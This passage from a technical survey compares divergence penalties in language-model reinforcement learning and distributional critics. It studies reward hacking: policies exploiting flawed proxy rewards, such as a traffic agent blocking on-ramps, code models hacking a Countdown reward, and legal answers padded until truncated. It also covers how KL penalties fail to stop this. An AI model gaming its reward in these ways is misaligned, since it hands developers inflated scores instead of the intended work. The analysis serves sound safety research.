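Other methods change how the limit works. *TROLL* (2025) projects each next-token distribution back into a KL trust region, which requires solving a small optimisation problem for every token. *BandPO* (2026) keeps ratio clipping but makes the bounds depend on the token's probability. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* sets stricter limits early in a response and caps the average divergence of everything written so far. If that cap is a third of the per-token limit, the error term in the first bound shrinks to a third of its size. This method had the best average on three years of AIME problems at every model size tested.

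Yao and colleagues object that DPPO stops updating a token once its probability has moved too far, but never moves it back. Their method, DRPO, adds a penalty on the squared change in probability. The penalty multiplies each update that moves the probability further from μ(w) by 1 − |π(w) − μ(w)|/δ. This factor reaches zero when the change equals δ and turns negative beyond that, which reverses the update. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six of their settings. DPPO came close once tuned, but its best threshold was 0.15 in one setting and 0.6 in another that used low-precision arithmetic.

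The reported δ for DRPO is 12.5, which is puzzling because a probability cannot change by more than 1. With that setting, the multiplier would stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and never become negative. Either the code defines δ differently or the gain comes from something else. Xiangxin Zhou is an author of the DPPO paper, the DRPO paper and the paper that varies the limit by position, so independent tests would help.

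Yao and colleagues also tried plain total variation as the penalty, and it did worse than DRPO. For a sampled token, the penalty multiplies outward updates by 1 − 1/(2δ) and inward ones by 1 + 1/(2δ), however far the token has moved. If δ is below ½, it reverses every outward update from the first step. If δ is above ½, it shrinks outward updates but never stops them. This is the same all-or-nothing behavior as in the optimum, but for single tokens. A threshold avoids the problem because, unlike the slope of total variation, it depends on the size of the change.

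## Which distances limit reward hacking?

Total variation does not depend on how rare a response was before training, and rarity matters when the reward is flawed. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to a strange piece of text that the reference model produces once in a million responses. Training raises the probability of this exploit to 1 per cent and scales down the probabilities of all other responses in proportion. The table shows the size of this change under each distance and the penalty at β = 0.05. The last column shows how much more reward the exploit must receive than other responses for the gain in average reward to offset the penalty.

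| Distance | Size of the change | Penalty at β = 0.05 | Break-even advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0002 | 0.017 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Reverse KL | 0.082 | 0.0041 | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 5.0 | 500 |

Fine-tuning makes the exploit u = 10,000 times as probable as before. The exploit's contribution to each distance is its new probability multiplied by roughly u for chi-squared, roughly log u (9.2) for reverse KL, and 1 for total variation.

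Using one β for all distances slightly exaggerates the contrast, because a chi-squared penalty is about twice as strong as a KL penalty near the reference. Comparing the exploit with the mostly harmless swap of "cat" and "kitten" (policy A in the four-word example) avoids this problem. Under reverse KL, the swap is 14 times as large a change as the exploit, whereas under chi-squared, the exploit is 24 times as large a change as the swap.

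### How far can the reward error shift?

Let e(y) be the error in the reward for response y, meaning the proxy reward that training uses minus the true reward. Let ē be its average under the reference model. The average error then shifts during training by

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(u − 1)(e − ē)] ≤ √( χ²(π‖π_ref) × Var_ref(e) ).

The equality holds because weighting reference samples by u gives averages under the policy, and subtracting the constant ē changes nothing, since u − 1 averages to zero. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. If the proxy reward rises by more than the right-hand side, the true reward must have risen too.

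Suppose the exploit's error is 100 and all other errors are zero. The variance under the reference is 0.000001 × 100², or 0.01, and the bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. The actual shift is also 1, since the policy now writes the exploit 1 per cent of the time.

Bounds based on other distances require different information about the error. For total variation, the shift is at most the distance times the range of the error. This again gives 1 here, but a developer rarely knows the largest error that any text could produce. For reverse KL, the shift is at most σ√(2 KL) if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1 and a KL of 0.082, this gives 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the true shift. The bound fails because the errors have this standard deviation but are far from normally distributed.

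The chi-squared bound needs only the variance, but even that is hard to measure. A sample of 10,000 reference responses has a 1 per cent chance of containing the exploit, and if the exploit is missing, the estimated variance is zero.

### True reward against proxy reward

Tracking reward hacking during training requires many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score during training.

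The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n responses
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning with PPO.

The first curve returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and the second at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats). It correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

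Runs with different KL penalty weights (β) all followed the same curve of gold score against KL, so the penalty worked like stopping early. At a given KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL of 10 nats doesn't indicate the same risk under both methods. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal at low KL, and a large change unrelated to the reward increases KL without affecting the reward.

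The same problem occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The problem also affects reward models that reason in writing before they score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these models do better than answer-only models on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

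A more recent measurement addresses how much KL a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, when true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The K part is the normal-distribution bound from above, applied to the reward itself. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones, and the best of m normal draws grows only as √(2 log m).

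They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M and log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2 and 99.0 per cent of the variation in the peak gain. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better in statistical tests. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse in every case.

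The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, rising by about 2.3 nats when there are ten times as many comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted samples rather than reinforcement learning, so the right budget for a PPO run could be quite different.

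Their bound levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. The decline may depend on which responses the proxy reward scores incorrectly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared several patterns of error. When the errors were in the highest-scoring responses, the win rate looked acceptable at small KL and collapsed as KL grew. When the proxy ranked the top 10 per cent correctly and all the rest incorrectly, the win rate came close to the optimum at moderate KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gap between the best policies for the proxy and for the true reward widens as β shrinks.

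### When the error has heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−st) for every s > 0. They first prove that if U has a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

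The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and scaling up the probabilities of all responses with rewards above t until they total c/t. Since each reward exceeds t, these responses together add about c or more to the average reward. If F(t) is their total probability under the reference, the KL is at most about (c/t) log(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

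The table applies this to c = 10, for a power-law tail with F(t) = t⁻³ and an exponential tail with F(t) = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Policy's probability above t | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail | Chi-squared, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

Under the power law, a more extreme exploit requires less KL because the policy has to use it less often. Under the exponential tail, the KL stays near 10 nats. Chi-squared rises steeply even under the power law. The variance bound implies that an error with finite variance cannot shift by 10 on average unless chi-squared is large. But if F(t) = t^(−1.5), the variance is infinite, and this construction drives chi-squared to zero as well.

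If the true reward has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference approaches zero gets no more true reward in the limit than the reference does. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity without any gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result for single numbers also holds for language models, because the construction scales the probabilities of all responses with the same reward equally, and a policy can reproduce any distribution over responses token by token.

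Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome, but Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if three further conditions hold: V has no upper bound, U has a continuous distribution, and X is independent of V. Independence is crucial because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, and the first shifts it towards ever higher values as β falls.

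In their counterexample, the error is not independent of V. V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Yet as selection for high U gets stronger, the average V returns to zero, because a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent response with no error.

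Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling 7B gave ambiguous results on random tokens. They also searched for text that Starling would score highly. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that wrote this text 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

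These tests cover two older reward models, and the search may have missed worse exploits. The results also don't explain why true reward falls in Gao and colleagues' curves, since light-tailed, independent errors would not cause that. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that produce large errors may also make responses worse.

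Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, and a check that returns 0 or 1 is already capped. However, a cap can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish very large gains or losses from even larger ones.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build the variance bound into DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u:

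−log σ( β[u⁺ + log u⁺] − β[u⁻ + log u⁻] ),

where + marks the preferred response and − the rejected one. The method also clips the quantity inside σ to a fixed range. For ratios well below 1, the logarithm dominates and the loss behaves like DPO. For large ratios, the linear term dominates, so the implied reward of a response grows in proportion to u. DPO must make a response about 22,000 times as likely to raise its implied reward by 10β, while χPO reaches that at a ratio of about 9.

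The new term is the derivative of f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, the function that defines half the chi-squared divergence plus reverse KL. The chi-squared part limits reward hacking. The KL part keeps every response's probability above zero, as a DPO-style loss requires, and the theory holds for any positive weight on it.

That protection is a guarantee that depends on coverage. The coverage coefficient of a policy is C = E_π[π/π_ref], which equals 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref). It is small when the reference often produces the responses that the policy produces. After training on n preference pairs, with β tuned for a given comparison policy, χPO falls short of that policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

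The proof has three steps:

1. A reward fitted to preferences has some mean squared error ε² on responses from the reference, and ε² shrinks as 1/n.
2. By the variance bound, its average error under a policy with coverage C is at most about ε√C.
3. The penalty subtracts about βC, and ε√C − βC can never exceed ε²/(4β). However far the trained policy moves, the penalty therefore covers all but a small, fixed part of the possible overestimate.

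A KL penalty fails at the third step because it can stay small while C is very large. In the opening example, KL is 0.082 and C is 101.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a safe response, to which the reference model gives probability ½, and two rare ones, to which it gives probability 1/(2n) each. The safe response has a reward of ½, the good rare response 1 and the bad one 0. The n training comparisons may well include neither rare response, so the fitted reward may swap their values. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the DPO optimum for the swapped reward gives nearly all its probability to the bad response. The χPO optimum gives the bad response 0.24 per cent and the safe response almost all the rest.

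A larger β makes DPO work in this case. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad response a probability of only 1.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues use a more complex example to show that no choice of β makes DPO work in general.

The guarantee holds only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the language model can represent the optimal policy. The bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the bound is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting results. The best β depends on the comparison policy's coverage, which a developer doesn't know.

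Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

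At their best settings, the two methods are indistinguishable given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO degrades far less than DPO when β is poorly chosen or training runs too long. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because χPO behaves like DPO with twice the β near the reference model. Doubling β seems too small a change to explain the results in the lower half of the table, but the experiment did not compare the methods at equal KL. χPO also lost eight points between two and four passes over the data at β = 0.05, so it delays overoptimisation but does not prevent it.

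### Penalties on actions and on visited states

Chi-squared preference optimisation treats a response as one choice, but an agent makes many choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends the variance bound to this setting and uses it to define reward hacking.

In their definition, a proxy is a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few automated cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A policy that maximises average speed blocks the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves fast while the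 cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their theorem measures each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

The lower bound on the true gain comes from subtracting r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy reward. The difference has variance 1 − r² under the reference, so the variance bound limits how far its average can shift. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared of 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. If chi-squared is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed.

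The guarantee requires a larger proxy gain when the correlation is weaker. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², again by Cauchy–Schwarz, and with r = 0.5 it must be above 87 per cent of that maximum for the guarantee to hold.

Chi-squared here compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits over time. The usual penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

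Occupancy has no simple formula, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell which policy visited a given state, and estimate the divergence from its output. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Higher is better.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
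| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Any penalty prevents the collapse. In the pandemic control and glucose tasks, measuring distance over visited states instead of actions matters much more than using chi-squared instead of KL. Chi-squared makes a large difference only in the gridworld, a small puzzle in which a robot waters tomatoes.

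Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent here because the model gives a single response. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between chi-squared and KL is small relative to the variation of 0.27 across KL runs, though chi-squared varied less.

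All of these scores use the β that gave the highest true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose β this way, so doing well with a poorly chosen β matters more than a slightly higher best score. Chi-squared did well over a wider range of settings than KL in these tests, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

### Objections to relying on a penalty

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) objects that every such penalty depends on a good reference. If the reference is poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy poor, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. The objection applies to Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees improvement only over the reference. Huang and colleagues' guarantee is broader because it applies to every policy that the reference covers well. For example, a reference that writes an excellent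 answer one time in ten has a coverage coefficient of only 10 for a policy that always writes that answer.

A second difficulty is that useful responses can be as rare as exploits under the reference model. If the reference finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, raising that rate to 1 per cent also gives a chi-squared of 100. No f-divergence can distinguish this improvement from an equally rare exploit that becomes equally common, because it depends only on probability ratios. The best remedy is to make the reward more reliable, which justifies a weaker penalty. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests how slowly extra comparisons improve the reward. *Chasing the Tail* suggests focusing them on the highest-scoring responses.

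A hack that is already likely under the reference model is the hardest for any penalty to prevent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs two proxy rewards for a small set of possible outputs. The first overrates rare, bad outputs. As the KL penalty weakens, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. The second overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls as soon as the penalty begins to weaken. Even a policy from a restricted family, with a limited budget, ends with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

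Language models show the same pattern. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models to write code for the Countdown puzzle. With a KL penalty to a fine-tuned reference, the reward hacking rate stayed above 96 per cent at every penalty strength tested. According to the paper, the penalty failed because the hacked programs reuse many tokens and patterns from the reference, which keeps the KL low. A method that also trains a discriminator using human demonstrations cut the rate to 1 per cent.

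Behaviour can change a lot even when the KL per token is low. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference's programs contained the hack. Raising that to 96 per cent requires a reverse KL of at least 4.25 nats over the whole response, but in a 400-token program this averages only 0.01 nats per token. At β = 0.05, the total penalty could be as low as 0.21, far less than the 1 unit of reward the hack adds. Chi-squared would be at least 91, and its penalty of at least 4.6 would prevent the increase. But if the reference already used the hack 30 per cent of the time, chi-squared could be as low as 2.1, too low to prevent it.

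A model may be able to hack a reward without producing unusual content. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Despite a KL penalty with β = 0.02, accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent, mainly because the answers grew until they hit a 256-token limit and were cut off before their final line. In a smaller test on 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped to 33 per cent while the logged KL was below 0.01. If the logged KL is an average per token, as GRPO software usually reports, the total over a full answer could reach 2.5 nats.

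The variance bound still holds for common hacks, but it offers little protection because the error has a large variance under the reference. Common hacks are also easier to find before training. A hack in 30 per cent of reference responses is almost certain to appear in a sample of 20, and a person comparing the proxy's scores with the responses could notice it. That inspection would miss the one-in-a-million exploit, which is the case where chi-squared differs most from KL.

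## What does learning whole reward distributions show about these distances?

PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. For each partly written response, the critic predicts the average reward the policy will go on to earn, and training reinforces responses that do better than predicted. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the full distribution of future reward instead of the average. It can therefore distinguish a response that will certainly earn 0.5 from one that is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, whereas an ordinary critic predicts 0.5 for both.

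Training such a critic requires a distance between the predicted distribution and a better estimate of it. These distributions are over numbers rather than texts, so they have a natural ground cost. A reward of 0.5 is plainly closer to 0.6 than to 5, whereas someone has to choose the distance between two words.

### Why the Wasserstein distance shrinks

Much of this research used video games, in which an agent earns rewards over many steps. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. If Z(x, a) is the random return after taking action a in state x, then

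Z(x, a) = R + γ Z(x′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward and x′ and a′ are the next state and action. The equation means that both sides have the same distribution. The distributional Bellman update uses it to improve a guess. It takes the current guess for each possible next state, multiplies every return in it by γ, adds the reward and mixes the results according to how likely each next state is.

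Suppose the reward is 0, and one guess puts all its probability on a return of 0 while another puts all of it on a return of ε. Their total variation is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite because they have no outcome in common. After one update, the two returns are 0 and γε. Total variation and KL are unchanged, but the Wasserstein distance has fallen from ε to γε. With γ = 0.9, the Wasserstein distance falls below 1 per cent of its original value after 44 updates.

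*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) proves this in general for a fixed policy. Each update multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance between two guesses, over all states and actions, by at most γ. Multiplying returns by γ shortens every transport distance by that factor, adding the same independent reward to both guesses cannot increase the distance, and averaging over next states cannot make the distance larger than the largest one among them. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true distribution from any starting guess. No f-divergence has this guarantee, because rescaling the outcomes leaves the probability ratios unchanged.

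The guarantee fails when the agent also switches to whichever action looks best. Suppose one action always earns 0, while another earns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, for a higher average of 0.01. A guess of 0.99 or −1.01 for the second action has a Wasserstein error of only 0.02. But its average is −0.01, so the agent picks the first action and predicts a return of exactly 0 for the preceding state, which has an error of 1. Bellemare and colleagues show that no metric between distributions avoids this problem, although the average returns still converge.

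### A coin that training gets wrong

The contraction result assumes that the learner can compute the updated distribution exactly. In practice, an agent observes one reward and one next state at a time, and the Wasserstein distance works poorly when single samples are used in place of the full distribution.

Take a coin that lands heads with probability p, and a model that predicts heads with probability θ. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the Wasserstein distance between them is |θ − p|, which is smallest at θ = p. After a single flip, however, the learner compares the model with a certain outcome. The distance is 1 − θ after heads and θ after tails, so the average loss is

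p(1 − θ) + (1 − p)θ = p + θ(1 − 2p).

When p is below one half, the average loss is smallest at θ = 0. For p = 0.3, the correct model has an average loss of 0.42, while a model that never predicts heads has a loss of 0.30. Longer training does not help, because the slope is the same at every θ.

Log loss, the sampled form of forward KL, does not have this bias because its average, −p log θ − (1 − p) log(1 − θ), is smallest at θ = p. Total variation has the same bias as Wasserstein here, as it did in TaiLr's estimate from single tokens.

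Larger samples reduce the bias but don't remove it. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) shows that with m flips per update, the loss is smallest at the median of the observed share of heads. For p = 0.6 and six flips, that median is two thirds. For p = 0.9 and five flips, it is 1, because all five land heads more than half the time. Even with 100 flips, the model learns to predict that any coin with p above 0.993 will always land heads.

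### C51, the Cramér distance and quantile regression

C51, introduced by Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, avoids the bias by fitting with KL. Its network assigns a probability to each of 51 possible returns, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the network predicts 2 as one possible return from the next state. The update moves that return to 2.98, which lies between the grid points 2.8 and 3.2. C51 splits the return's probability between them, with 55 per cent going to 2.8 and 45 per cent to 3.2, which keeps the average at 2.98. It then minimises the KL divergence from this projected distribution to the network's prediction. Without the projection, KL would usually be infinite, because the updated returns rarely fall on the grid.

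C51 therefore uses the distance between returns to build the target, then fits it by minimising KL. In a small cliff-walking test, this captured the spread of the true returns much more accurately than minimising a sampled Wasserstein loss.

On 57 Atari games, C51 had a median score of 178 per cent of the human baseline, compared with 79 per cent for DQN, the agent it was built on. The means were 701 and 228 per cent. A correction to a single game's score lowered C51's mean from the 1,010 per cent first published, so the median is the safer comparison. C51 still chose actions by their average return, so its advantage came from learning better averages rather than from using the rest of the distribution to make decisions. When these results were published, C51 had no guarantees for learning from samples, a gap that *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later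 addressed.

The Cramér distance removes the bias by changing the distance. Let F(z) be the probability of a return of at most z. On a line, the Wasserstein distance is the area between two such curves, ∫ |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)| dz, and the Cramér distance squares the gap:

∫ (F_P(z) − F_Q(z))² dz.

For the coin, this equals (θ − p)². Averaged over single flips, it becomes p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ², which equals (θ − p)² + p(1 − p). The extra term doesn't depend on θ, so the minimum stays at θ = p. Squared and absolute errors differ here because the mean minimises squared error, while the median minimises absolute error.

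The table compares the distances on the two examples, using log loss for KL.

| Distance | Certain returns 0 and ε | After one update | Best θ from single flips, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Infinite | Infinite | 0.3 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | ε | γε | 0 |
| Cramér | ε | γε | 0.3 |

C51's projection already fits this pattern. Among distributions on its grid, the 55–45 split is the closest in Cramér distance to a guaranteed return of 2.98. The closest in Wasserstein distance puts all the probability on 2.8, which lowers the average.

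In the Cramér paper, Bellemare and colleagues also trained a network to predict a song's year, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 numerical features. Training with the Cramér distance gave the lowest squared error and the lowest Wasserstein loss on test songs, while training with the sampled Wasserstein loss did significantly worse. Training with KL was slightly better at assigning probability to the exact year, which is what the KL loss measures.

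Quantile regression still aims to minimize the Wasserstein distance, but it trains on a different loss. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) train a network to output N returns, each with a fixed probability of 1/N. This is the reverse of C51, which fixes the returns and learns their probabilities. Each of the N returns estimates a quantile, a value below which a given share of returns falls. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the estimate is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high, so the estimate settles where about nine in ten sampled returns lie below it.

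For the coin with p = 0.3 and N = 10, the estimates correctly settle at seven zeros and three ones. With N = 1, the only estimate is the median, which is again 0. The quantile losses have the same minimum as the true Wasserstein distance, and their gradients are unbiased even from one sample. Dabney and colleagues also prove that the Bellman update followed by this fit still contracts by γ if the distance is the largest gap between corresponding quantiles. A smoothed version of the method had a median Atari score 33 points above C51's.

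### Reward distributions for language models

The contraction result matters less for text. Developers often set γ to 1, which removes the guaranteed shrinkage. Responses also end, so a critic can learn from the final reward instead of its own earlier predictions.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use this to avoid Bellman updates altogether. They train a small network to predict the distribution of the final reward if the reference model finishes a partly written response. Under a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy chooses the next token y with probability proportional to

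π_ref(y) × E[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might finish after y. This formula holds because adding a token to a text has only one possible result, unlike an action in many games.

Choosing tokens by their average reward can pick the wrong one. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.1, and another to a reward of 1 in 5 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average. But at β = 0.1, E[exp(r/β)] is 2.7 for the first and about 1,100 for the second, so if the reference model gives them equal probability, the optimal policy is about 400 times as likely to choose the second. This makes sense because the policy can also choose later tokens that make the reward of 1 more likely.

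When the reward for a mathematics problem is either 0 or 1, the probability of success determines the whole reward distribution. Zhou and colleagues fit this probability with binary cross-entropy, the log loss from the coin example. They compared Q♯ with CD, an earlier method that puts the average reward into the exponential. In both methods, a 1-billion-parameter network guided an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose parameters stayed fixed.

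| Method | GSM8K, Llama 3 | KL from reference | MATH, Llama 3.1 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.1% | – | 43.9% | – |
| CD | 77.8% | 6.39 | 45.3% | 26.8 |
| Q♯ | 78.4% | 2.65 | 46.7% | 8.69 |

The formulas help explain CD's larger KL. If two tokens have success chances of 50 and 25 per cent and β = 0.1, Q♯ favours the better one by about 2 to 1 and CD by about 12 to 1. The choice of loss had a smaller effect. With everything else in Q♯ unchanged, replacing squared error with cross-entropy raised accuracy on held-out problems from 81.4 to 82.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 65.4 to 67.4 per cent on MATH.

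*Start Classifying* (2026) isolates the effect of the critic's loss in PPO. Its critic predicts a probability for each reward on a grid, but the policy update uses only the average, so the paper does not present the method as distributional. When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, the average determines the distribution, and a critic trained with squared error would learn that average given enough data. Any gain must therefore come from easier or better-calibrated learning.

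The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem. The critics' targets ranged from a single grid cell to HL-Gauss, a bell curve centred on the observed reward.

| Critic's loss | Average accuracy | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Cross-entropy, success or failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| Cross-entropy, nearest cell | 14.9% | 43.6% |
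| Cross-entropy, split between two cells | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| Cross-entropy, bell curve | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The squared-error critic was too optimistic about responses that were likely to fail. On one set of problems, failed responses received an average penalty of 0.60, and successful ones received an average bonus of 0.23. With the bell curve, the penalty and bonus both averaged about 0.46.

The ranking of the cross-entropy targets is less certain. Every observed reward is 0 or 1, so the nearest-cell and two-cell targets are almost identical, yet their accuracies differ by 2.7 points. This gap may reflect variation between runs, and it is nearly as large as the bell curve's advantage over squared error. But that advantage also appeared with Qwen3-4B-Base, where accuracy rose from 15.3 to 17.2 per cent, and on questions that required a search tool.

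Other recent methods keep more of the distribution. *DisPPO* adds quantile-based return distributions to PPO and tests them on mathematics, database queries and tool use. *Beyond Scalar Critics* trains a critic jointly on categorical and quantile predictions, and argues that an average doesn't show the long tails of the returns. That argument is stronger for graded or noisy rewards than for a reward of 0 or 1, because the average of a 0-or-1 reward determines its whole distribution.

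*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) addresses noisy rewards. Its critic starts with random numbers and learns a velocity that carries them to plausible returns. Training minimises squared error in the velocity, with extra terms for the lowest and highest returns. To judge a token, the method sorts the returns predicted before and after it, then subtracts each earlier return from the later return of the same rank. The Wasserstein distance on a line pairs values in the same way, but *DFPO* keeps the sign of each difference. Zhu and colleagues report better results than PPO under noisy supervision in dialogue, mathematics and science. Since the method changes the critic's architecture, the loss and the treatment of the tails together, the gains can't be credited to one distance.

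A reward distribution can also help without a critic. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each reward with its quantile among the reference model's responses. If there are no ties, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalising constant Z, which normally takes too much computation to calculate, is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1). The policy can then learn from single scored responses instead of pairs. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantile as the baseline that GRPO subtracts from each reward in a group, and does not learn a return distribution.

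### What carries over to policies

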